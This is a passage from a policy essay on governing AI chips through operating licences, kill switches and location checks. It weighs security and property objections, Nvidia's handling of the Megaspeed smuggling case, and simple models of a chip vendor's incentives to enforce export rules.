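If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, *p* must be below 0.74. According to the paper, verification could detect cheating early enough to keep *p* below this limit. The result depends heavily on the value of winning, as the paper acknowledges. If a state thinks winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so even a small head start might be tempting. The model's assumption that losing is worth nothing also favors the agreement. If the loser kept 0.3 of the value, the limit in the original example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

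The same model gives a reason to doubt shared off-switches. If one state finds a way round the rules, its rival's chips are still locked into them, which gives the cheat a longer lead and makes cheating more attractive. The paper suggests that an agreement might be more stable if the chips could only verify what each side was doing, not enforce anything, because a state that caught its rival cheating could then respond at once with its own chips. But such an agreement could also collapse very quickly, because both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

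Enforced rules would make leaving slower but not impossible. A state that wanted to leave could start making chips without the mechanism, but this could take years because no country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. The other members would have some time to react, and in the meantime the state could use its existing chips only in ways that didn't require the other members' signatures.

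## The case against any outside key-holder

Dividing the governance key among five governments still leaves a data-centre owner dependent on them. If three of the five must sign to keep the owner's chips running, no single government could stop the chips, but any three could by refusing. Some critics therefore oppose every arrangement that gives an outsider this power. They think a chip should work for whoever bought it, and that a government that suspects the owner of smuggling should investigate the owner rather than interfere with the chip.

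Part of the opponents' case is about property. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 article in an Oxford journal of international affairs, likens operating licences to the digital locks on films and software, which let a seller control a product after selling it and have tied customers to particular suppliers. An AI company that bought chips under thirty-day licences would pay the full price for something closer to a lease. A buyer who knew the terms in advance could hardly claim to have been deceived, but would have little choice if every advanced chip came with them.

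### A key worth stealing

The security argument is that somebody will eventually steal or misuse any mechanism that can stop chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from August 2025, calls such mechanisms "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security has several layers, so that one failure cannot bring down the whole system, but a kill switch creates a single point of failure. The owner cannot remove a switch built into the hardware if somebody finds a flaw in it. Nvidia compares a built-in switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

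The statement lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines among the things that use Nvidia's processors. That makes the danger sound broader than it is, because most proposals cover only data-centre chips. Nvidia also criticises secret controls, whereas an operating licence would be public. But a hospital that rents computing power from a data centre would still suffer if the chips there stopped working, whether or not the mechanism was secret.

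Security researchers made a similar argument about encryption ten years earlier. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, opposed proposals to make technology companies guarantee police access to encrypted data. The fifteen authors included Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip. Neumann (2015) and the same co-authors also published a shorter version as a magazine column, and several of its warnings apply to AI chips:

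- A key that unlocks everything attracts thieves. Chinese agents had already broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their spies the United States was watching.
- Every new feature can interact with existing ones and create flaws that nobody planned for.
- If one government can demand access, others will too, and somebody has to decide which of them deserve it.

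An operating licence does not decrypt anything, so another of their objections does not apply to AI chips, that police access would have forced companies to keep keys they now delete straight after use.

The column also assumes that police would want data quickly, which would make it impractical to store keys offline or split them among several holders, as engineers normally do with very valuable keys. Chip licences are usually less urgent. A governor that issued thirty-day licences could keep its main key offline, as ICANN does, and sign the daily renewals with a second key that it could replace if stolen. A governor that wanted to be able to halt chips within an hour would lose much of this advantage.

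The harm a thief could do with a stolen key depends on the design. If a chip stops when it receives a signed order, the thief can stop every chip that receives one. If a chip needs a current licence to run, the thief can mainly keep running chips that the governor wants to stop. To stop other people's chips, an attacker would have to prevent the governor from renewing those chips' licences, and renewing them before they are due would give the governor time to recover.

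In Petrie's firmware scheme, a chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any it has used before. A thief with the governance key and access to an owner's servers might load a licence with the highest possible number and a tiny allowance. The chip would use up the allowance almost at once and then reject every genuine licence. Limiting how far the number can jump would slow the attack, but the attack is still the kind of unplanned interaction that Neumann and his co-authors worried about.

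Defenders of governance keys can reply that AI chips already depend on a firmware key that the vendor controls, not the chips' owners. Someone who stole Nvidia's key could write an update that disabled chips, and a government might be able to order Nvidia to write one. Nvidia endorses "timely patching" in the same statement that rejects kill switches, and firmware patches rely on this key.

The licensing risk is greater than the firmware risk. Nvidia says that it patches with the user's knowledge and consent, and a careful owner can try an update on a few machines before installing it on the rest. An owner can also ignore an update and keep using the chips, which would stop working without a new operating licence. Adding a governor would also leave the firmware risk in place, because the vendor would still have its key.

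Location reporting avoids most of the danger because it doesn't require the ability to disable a chip. An attacker who took over the landmark servers could falsify reports or learn where chips were, but could not shut down a data centre. Some risk remains, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports critics' concern that a chip that "calls home" gives attackers another way in. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also notes that some data centres deliberately have no internet connection.

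The industry's doubts that tracking would work at all deserve less weight. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Representative Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it, but on 30 November 2026 the company announced its own location checks for some customers.

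### Buyers abroad

Nvidia had a pressing reason to deny that its chips had kill switches. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

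Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. If that is true, proposing the feature in Washington was enough to bring suspicion on chips that did not have it.

The H20 brought in only about $50 million in Nvidia's first full quarter after the summons, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). But China's share of Nvidia's revenue had already fallen from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024 as the United States tightened its restrictions, so the summons can explain only part of the decline.

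The more powerful H200 also had trouble reaching Chinese customers after the US government approved its sale to them. China restricted imports and encouraged companies to buy Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s ended up waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

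It is hard to tell how much of China's reluctance to accept the H200 was due to distrust. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET attributes it to China's preference for developing its own chip industry, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Chinese AI companies seem to want American hardware. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting their developers used Blackwell chips despite the export ban. The Chinese government may therefore have found the backdoor allegation useful for steering companies away from a product they wanted, and a real off-switch would make that allegation true.

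Allied and neutral buyers matter more to this argument than Chinese ones, because the United States already refuses to sell China its best chips. CSIS compares the chips to the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying it, partly over concerns about American control through its software. Rising costs and a desire for strategic autonomy also influenced them, so the case does not show how many sales the software alone would have lost. CSIS thinks European and Israeli chip companies could gain customers because of similar concerns, even if their products were no better technically.

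For now, Nvidia can afford to lose some buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rules on data centres that serve Chinese customers could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that total revenue would be unaffected because unmet demand for its chips was so large. But governments can plan further ahead, and Vipra notes that China, India and the European Union are all backing RISC-V, an open standard that lets chip designers avoid depending on companies such as Arm and Intel. If outside keys speed up this work, the keys will eventually govern a smaller share of the world's chips.

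A shared or independent governor might reassure some of these buyers, but Vipra doubts that the technology can create the trust it needs. If the United States can impose controls on its own, other countries cannot be sure that it isn't also making chips without those controls, or keeping a backdoor into the monitoring system. Proposals for joint control try to solve this through inspections of designs, factories and finished chips. But rivals would then have to show each other some of their most valuable trade secrets before anybody could be reassured.

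### From smuggling to other uses

Vipra also warns of function creep, in which a government acquires a power for one purpose and gradually uses it for others. Police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children, for example, and end up using it for mass surveillance. An operating licence would be prone to this because, once chips have the mechanism, a governor could easily add new conditions without changing the hardware. It could begin by refusing licences to smugglers, then refuse them to companies that owed taxes or hosted a banned newspaper.

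Export policy gives this fear some support. In January 2026, the United States began considering H200 sales to China on conditions that included checks on buyers, independent testing of the chips, and no reduction in the production capacity available to American customers. It also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. The capacity condition and the tariff look more like industrial policy and revenue-raising than security measures. Foster announced his plan for operating licences before Congress had passed the bill on location checks.

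Scott Alexander answered the more sweeping version of this objection in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Under the plan, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell their chips.

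Alexander compares these rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can search. He concedes that the system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes serious shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14 and most people are unaffected. He guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. No one would need a licence for a laptop, since training one leading AI model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

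He also points out that governments already require banks to identify their customers, and that the January 2026 export rules made chip vendors do the same with little protest. This reasonably answers the objection that a register of AI chips would be a drastic new form of surveillance. Critics could cite the same examples as evidence that people get used to such powers, which makes the next extension easier.

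Plan A would eventually put software in data centres that would let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. The comparison with medicines works less well for these off-switches, because a drug regulator can stop a pharmacy's next delivery but cannot deactivate the pills a patient already has. Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out the parts meant to spread it.

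AI chips are also general-purpose, so a key-holder that wanted to prevent only dangerous uses would have to know something about what the chips' owners were computing. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can check that a power station isn't diverting uranium to weapons without knowing anything about the people who use its electricity. Checking only a chip's location requires much less information, which makes such checks easier to limit by law, but a vendor could still add an off-switch later through a firmware update.

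### Enforcement without a switch

Opponents of outside keys disagree about what should replace them. Vipra is sceptical of the export controls themselves, while CSIS wants to enforce them with more investigators and better intelligence. Several methods of enforcement leave the chip under its owner's control.

One alternative to an outside key-holder is attestation that the owner starts when an auditor asks for it. This would show that the chips are genuine but not where they are, so the auditor would also have to time the replies or visit the site and connect to the machines directly. CSIS proposes giving companies that volunteer for verification easier access to American technology. Nvidia also accepts optional software under the user's control, though it requires some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, so that software is not entirely optional.

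Physical inspection would need more people in the countries through which smugglers move chips. CSIS recommends posting BIS attachés there and running joint investigations with the authorities in places such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Local officials may be able to enter warehouses that American inspectors cannot.

Sworn declarations cost much less. Under the November 2026 rules, large data centres that want to buy Nvidia's chips must certify that they do not serve Chinese customers. A dishonest company can lie, but prosecutors may then have an easier case, because they can compare one signed statement with the company's customer records.

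Prosecution works only if smugglers expect to lose by breaking the law. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit of *G* if nobody catches them. If the authorities catch them, with probability *q*, they lose the profit and pay a penalty worth *F*. Smuggling then loses money on average when

*q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *G*.

To deter a violation, the penalty has to be more than nine times the profit if the chance of getting caught is 10%, but only more than the profit if the chance is 50%. Better inspections can therefore make up for lighter penalties. Neither inspections nor penalties help much against a shell company with no assets, unless prosecutors can reach the people behind it.

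### What would still get through

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, began in 2024 and shows how slow ordinary enforcement can be. In December 2026, Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after failing to get access for some inspections of its shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had still found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. Stopping sales does not affect the chips Megaspeed already has. Operating licences would have let a governor stop those chips without waiting for proof. That would be useful if Megaspeed is guilty, but critics fear that a governor could do the same to an innocent company.

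Other suspects may be gone before an investigation starts. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers' shell companies disappear as the relabelled chips leave for China. Some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs. Huang told the senators that the diversion happens among "our customers' customers' customer", so a declaration from Nvidia's direct buyer might be honest and still reveal nothing about it.

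Under owner-controlled attestation, many chips would also fail to respond for innocent reasons. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that does not respond may be switched off. An inspector could ask the owner to turn it on, but would need enough time and staff to follow up thousands of such cases.

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without smuggling them, by renting access to data centres abroad. A chip in Singapore could be rented to an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same in both cases. An outside governor would also need to know who the data centre's customers were to decide which licences to withhold. CSIS proposes requiring cloud companies to verify their customers and monitor high-risk work, which raises the privacy concerns again but does not require a new key.

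An outside key would make the most difference for chips in places where the enforcing government has no authority. Within its own borders, a government can ask a court to order a data centre to shut down, and can cut off the electricity if the owner refuses. American officials can't do that in Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold H100s. Operating licences built into future chips could let them shut down chips there, but would also let them shut down a law-abiding data centre in Switzerland.

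## Whether a seller would enforce rules against its own customers

If a chip vendor held the governance key, it would sometimes have to act against companies whose orders it wanted. The vendor would lose money immediately if it refused a customer, but would be harmed by ignoring a breach only if outsiders found out.

Let *M* be the profit the vendor expects from future sales to a suspect buyer, *p* the chance that outsiders learn of a breach the vendor ignored, and *F* the penalty if they do. A vendor that cared only about money would act against the buyer when

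*p* × *F* > *M*.

Suppose a buyer has diverted a $1 billion shipment of AI chips and is about to place another order, on which the vendor would make $700 million. That order would be worth about $930 million at a 75% margin, which is the figure Senator John Kennedy gave for Nvidia's margin on such chips in a December 2026 hearing, according to STVR's *Šéf Nvidie vypovedal pred americkým senátom takmer tri hodiny* (2026). If the penalty for ignoring the diversion is twice the value of the diverted shipment, or $2 billion, the break-even chance of exposure is 700 ÷ 2,000, or 35%. A vendor that thinks exposure is less likely than that can expect to make more money by ignoring the diversion.

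A penalty based on the shipment may not restrain the vendor if the customer is very large. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, had bought more than $4.5 billion of chips from Nvidia. Nvidia would make about $3.4 billion in profit on another $4.5 billion of sales. If such a customer had diverted $1 billion of chips, the vendor would make more money by ignoring the breach, even if it was certain to be discovered.

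In the model, the vendor loses the whole order when it refuses a buyer. In a shortage, it can sell most of the chips to other buyers. If it could sell nine-tenths of them at the same margin, it would lose only $70 million, and the break-even chance would fall to 3.5%. Nvidia was in roughly this position in November 2026, when it said unmet demand would make up for sales lost to new export rules. Enforcement would cost much more in a slump, so a vendor's good behaviour during a boom is weak evidence of what it would do when orders are scarce.

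The penalty may also be much larger than the fine. On the day of the December hearing, Nvidia was worth over a trillion dollars less than at its high for the year, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Fears of an AI bubble and turmoil at the top of the company contributed to the fall. If the exposure of ignored smuggling cost shareholders just 1% of a trillion dollars, that would add $10 billion to the penalty. The break-even chance would then drop to about 6%, though a sales manager with a quarterly target might still care more about the order.

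### The advantage of not knowing

If the penalty depends on what the vendor knew, outsiders have to discover the diversion and then prove that the vendor knew about it. Suppose they would discover it 70% of the time and could prove knowledge in half of those cases. The overall chance of a penalty would be 35%, which is the break-even point. A vendor that inspects few sites and keeps few records might reduce the chance of proof from 50% to 25%. The chance of a penalty would then be 17.5%, and the vendor would profit from ignoring the diversion.

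A vendor could tolerate smuggling without ever deciding to, simply by avoiding learning about it. Representative Brian Mast accused Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of "willful blindness" after questioning him in private, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). In a written statement to the Senate, quoted at length in Republic World's *'Don't Believe Megaspeed Was Diverting Chips to China'*, Huang denied that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them. An honest company would say the same, but the statement could also be true of a company that had asked its customers very few questions.

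A vendor that runs the location checks has even more influence over the chance of exposure. It decides where to put the landmark servers, how many failed checks count as a problem, and whom to tell. Suppose journalists and investigators would expose an ignored breach 20% of the time on their own, but 80% of the time if BIS received every failed check directly. The expected penalty would be $400 million in the first case and $1.6 billion in the second. With $700 million at stake, the vendor would act on the breach only if BIS received the results.

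### Using the key too much

A vendor might also refuse licences it should grant. Used chips compete with new ones, so the vendor could profit by refusing to license resold chips. Suppose data centres want to resell 10,000 chips, and blocking those sales would lead the buyers to purchase 2,500 new chips at $40,000 each. At a 75% margin, the vendor would earn an extra $75 million. It could call every refusal a precaution against smuggling, and sometimes it would be right, because smugglers buy from resellers.

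A vendor could also renew licences faster for some cloud companies than for others. Nvidia runs its own cloud and, according to KIOS, provides extensive financing to other technology companies, so it has a stake in which of its customers succeed. A vendor could make renewal conditional on a support contract, or delay renewal for customers who had started buying a rival's chips. Nvidia has not been able to do any of this with Fleet Intelligence, which cannot stop a chip.

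A long dispute over Polish trains shows that misuse of this kind can be very hard to establish. Several Impuls regional trains, made by Newag, would not start after maintenance at independent workshops. One workshop, SPS, wanted to tow a stranded train with a working one, but the working train stopped too, according to RailTarget. With more than half of the trains out of service, the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", which did not appear in 20,000 pages of documentation.

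SPS faced contractual penalties for every day of delay, so it hired the ethical hacking group Dragon Sector. The group reported finding code that locked a train if it stood idle for too long, and code that used GPS to lock trains at independent workshops, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). If that is right, the manufacturer was using a location check to keep repair work for itself.

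Newag denies it. The company says an independent audit it commissioned found no hidden locks, according to Super Biznes' *Newag chce uchylenia immunitetu posłanki Matysiak! W tle afera z pociągami Impuls*. It has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts for a total of more than 11.5 million zlotys, claiming copyright infringement, unfair competition and damage to its reputation. It accuses them of unlawfully interfering with the trains' software, though Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company has conceded that the hackers did not modify it. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry. Newag also wants parliament to lift the immunity of a member who raised the matter there, so that it can sue her.

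The hackers published their findings in late 2023, and in 2026 the two sides still disagreed about whether the locks had existed. A vendor's refusal to license a chip should be easier to investigate, because the chip would report that it had no valid licence, whereas the trains appeared to have broken down. The owner would still need to know the reason for the refusal. The copy-protection bodies deal with this by listing the permitted grounds for revocation in their contracts.

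A vendor with both temptations might be lenient towards its largest customers and strict with small ones, especially those that resold chips or bought from rivals. Someone with access to all its decisions could test for this by comparing how often it refused each kind of customer after similar failed checks.

### Megaspeed and the unopened boxes

Nvidia has already had to decide whether to keep selling to Megaspeed, a very large customer under suspicion. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed as part of an investigation into the company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June.

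Huang explained the decision to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Teams that Nvidia sent to Malaysia found no evidence of smuggling, but on one visit Megaspeed refused to let them check certain boxes, according to cash.ch's *Nvidia-Chef verteidigt sich im US-Kongress gegen Schmuggel-Vorwürfe*. Huang said data centres often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months before installing them, but Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look at them all. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales. Location software would not have settled the matter, because it relies on the chip responding to a server, which a chip can't do while it is in a box.

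The decision counts in Nvidia's favour because the company gave up a customer that had spent billions of dollars, even though it had no proof that the customer had broken the law. But a vendor that cared only about money might have done the same, because the request for records had just made exposure more likely and Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere. The refused inspection alone would also have been a good reason to drop the customer. It would help to know whether that refusal came before or after the government asked for the records.

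Huang said he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, so at least five months passed before Nvidia put the company on its list. The delay was not necessarily a failure, since a vendor that dropped every customer under investigation would punish innocent ones. An operating licence would make the choice harder, because besides deciding whether to sell the customer more chips, the vendor would also have to decide whether to stop the ones it had already paid for.

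It was also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for such decisions. According to The Korea Times, lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Mast said afterwards that Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that made chips for video games. Huang said in his statement that Nvidia had legal and finance departments with a team for export controls, and that it had now created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

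Nvidia's contact with the investigators has also drawn criticism. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Teter emailed the BIS agents on the Megaspeed case in August 2025 and said that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work.

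According to an extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), companies do sometimes talk to agents about cases that involve them, but these agents were alarmed that Nvidia had named their superior. People familiar with the matter said the case moved to the Justice Department to protect it from any appearance of influence. The email does not seem to have helped Megaspeed, which now faces a criminal inquiry. Even so, a vendor with access to senior officials might make exposure less likely, whether or not Nvidia was trying to.

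### What Nvidia has said about diversion

In November 2025, five months after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. When Warren asked him about the statement at the 2026 hearing, Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

The statement and the listing are compatible, because a closed box does not prove that anyone has smuggled its contents. But "no diversion" could describe both a customer that let inspectors count every chip and one that kept some boxes shut. A governor would have to report these cases differently. If Nvidia had been required to report every inspection it could not complete, BIS could have decided for itself what the closed boxes meant.

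In October 2026, according to Infobae, Nvidia said the diversion that authorities and the media had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. That may be true of the cases found so far, but the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 suggests a bigger problem. That averages 225,000 a year, more than a quarter of the 805,000 AI chips that AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) says Huawei was expected to produce in 2025. Huawei's chips are also less powerful than Nvidia's best.

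By December 2026, Huang had partly changed the position he gave Bloomberg. He told the senators he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, and that he knew of one case in which a server maker's employees had diverted them. He still said that Nvidia had complied with export law and was continuing to investigate Megaspeed. Warren cited reports that Megaspeed's chips were appearing in a data-centre project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors. He said his statements had been truthful, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

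The criminal investigations are still open and may end without charges. Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers, but they regard the company as a witness, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Nvidia says it cooperates with all such requests. Attorney General Todd Blanche said he had no reason to call the company anything but "a good corporate citizen".

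No public evidence so far establishes that Nvidia knowingly ignored a breach. The more plausible criticism is that it did not look hard enough, since a seller whose liability depends on what it knows has a reason not to investigate. Nvidia may also have missed breaches innocently, because Huang says the chips are diverted several sales after Nvidia's own. But if Nvidia cannot follow its chips that far, it lacks some of the knowledge that would make a vendor good at governing them.

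### Lobbying over the rules

Vendors can also try to change the rules they would enforce, as Nvidia did in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American companies first claim on AI chips. That September, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade group, expressed serious concerns about the bill to congressional leaders in its *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act 9.5.25* (2025).

On 3 December 2025, Huang met President Trump and Republican senators. He told reporters that he supported export control and that American companies should get the best chips, get the most of them and get them first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). That sounds much like the purpose of the bill that Senator Jim Banks had championed. Exactly a year later, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens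 of lobbyists to fight the bill. Eastland reports that Huang said he did not know its details and did not recall calling it detrimental, although he had called it that to journalists.

If Banks's figure is right, Nvidia spent about 0.2% of what it later earned from China in a single quarter of 2026. The campaign is weak evidence about how Nvidia would treat a smuggler, since a company can oppose a law and still obey it. It is more relevant to the details of a governance scheme, such as how many failed checks should trigger a report. A vendor would understand those details better than most legislators and would have plenty of money to argue for lenient rules.

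The vendor might also sincerely think the rules are wrong. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says restrictions have not slowed China's progress in AI and that Nvidia needs to compete around the world. AI Frontiers replies that selling chips abroad strengthens rivals of American AI companies, and notes that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 models in 2024 on US hardware. Even if Huang is right, a vendor that operated the keys and thought a rule was pointless might too often give suspicious-looking buyers the benefit of the doubt.

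The industry's position on location checks is harder to interpret. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed mechanisms potentially infeasible and warned that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips. It also said its members were fully committed to export controls. But according to Representative Foster, Nvidia had privately told him that it could comply.

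Both may be true. The association speaks for many companies, and a small chip designer may find a mandate much harder to meet than Nvidia would. But by December 2025, three months before the association's statement, Nvidia had demonstrated a way to locate its newest chips. Nvidia could have told Congress publicly which requirements it could meet.

Six companies signed a letter supporting the Chip Security Act, arguing that location verification would bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* opposes the bill on the grounds that a legal mandate would make American technology look as if the government controlled it, but it agrees that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify locations. A vendor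 may therefore be willing to build the checks, but it has a conflict of interest when a check gives it a reason to drop a good customer.

### What could change the vendor's incentive

A larger fine would help, but with only a 10% chance of exposure, it would have to be $7 billion, or seven times the value of the diverted shipment, to make the vendor in the original example act. Making the vendor liable whether or not it knew about the diversion might be more effective. Avoiding inspections would then no longer protect it, and it would have a reason to find out where its chips had gone.

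Holding the vendor liable for breaches it didn't know about could also discourage it from reporting those it later found. Suppose it had to pay $200 million even for a breach that it reported itself. Reporting would then cost it $900 million, including the profit on the lost order, and the break-even chance of exposure would rise from 35% to 45%. Waiving the penalty for prompt reports would bring the break-even chance back to 35%, but would also let the vendor be careless about whom it sold to. The law could limit the waiver to vendors that had made certain checks before the sale.

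If the vendor also issued operating licences, it would need to be liable for wrongful refusals too. Otherwise the vendor might find it cheapest to disable the chips of any small customer that looked doubtful. Having to compensate customers would give it a reason to investigate first, and might make it less profitable to block resales on the pretext of security.

Mandatory reporting would make exposure more likely without raising the fine. It would work best if the landmark servers sent failed checks to BIS and the vendor at the same time, because a vendor that first decided which failures were credible would still control much of the evidence. The duty would have to cover every vendor, or customers could avoid it by changing suppliers. Huang may object to this less than Nvidia's past lobbying suggests. He told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, and promised to share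 information with the government.

The US government already offers easier exports in return for reporting. A rule that took effect in November 2026 added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if those companies meet the rule's reporting requirements. A similar exemption for vendors could make reporting profitable, though BIS would have to check that the reports were complete.

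An outside audit could deter a vendor from ignoring breaches even if it covered only a small sample. Suppose an ignored breach leaves ten alerts that the vendor has marked as harmless, and an auditor examines a random 5% of all such alerts. The chance of picking at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, which is above the break-even point. This assumes that the auditor recognises and reports the problem. If the vendor could combine all ten alerts into one case, the chance would fall to 5%, so someone other than the vendor should decide what counts as a case. The same auditor could review refusals to see whether the vendor was using the key against resellers or competitors.

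The most severe penalty would be to suspend the vendor's right to export. If a suspension cost the vendor $15 billion in profit and the government always imposed it, the break-even chance of exposure would be below 5%. But a vendor as important as Nvidia might doubt that the government would impose it. According to The Korea Times, President Trump has acknowledged that he supported Huang's return as chief executive in November 2026 partly because he was concerned about the falling stock market. A suspension would probably make the shares fall further.

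If the vendor thinks the government is only 10% likely to suspend its exports after a breach becomes public, its expected loss from that threat is $1.5 billion, less than the fine in the original example. A ninety-day ban on sales through the reseller involved might cost the vendor only $3 billion, but it would be twice as strong a deterrent if it were automatic.

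## What an outside key-holder must still trust the vendor for

If a vendor has too much incentive to be lenient with its best customers, someone else could hold the governance key. The vendor would still design the circuit that checks licences, install the device keys that identify the chips, and sign the firmware. An outside key-holder's refusal to license a chip has no effect unless the vendor has done this work properly.

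An outside key-holder must still trust the vendor to build the licence check well, and a weak check seems more likely to come from carelessness than sabotage. A back door in the circuit would be in every chip the vendor sold, where a rival or a customer might find it years later, so it would be a riskier way to help a smuggler than ignoring a failed location check. A licence check earns the vendor nothing, so the vendor may not put its best engineers on it, and an outsider could struggle to tell a weak check from a strong one.

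### From the layout to the finished chip

The vendor designs the chip's layout, and a factory makes the chip from it. The layout could contain a flaw, or the finished chip could differ from the layout, so an outsider has to examine both. In his 2025 paper on off-switches, Petrie proposes auditing the final layout, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips.

The sample can be fairly small. Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Suppose a vendor makes a million chips and somebody at the factory has altered 10,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors take apart 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of finding at least one altered chip in the sample. At $40,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $12 million, or $12 for every chip made, plus the cost of examining them. If only 1,000 chips had been altered, the chance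 that the same sample would include one falls to 26%.

The inspectors would have to pick the chips themselves, because the vendor could otherwise give them untampered ones. They would also need to compare the chips with the vendor's layout, which is among its most valuable secrets. A mistake in the layout itself would be in every chip, but the inspectors would have to recognise it among the 80 billion transistors of an H100.

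### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie's off-switch spreads thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip. Chip designers routinely include circuits from other companies, so a separate firm could design the block and publish the design for anyone to examine.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the governor, probably through the chip's owner.
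2. If the governor approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
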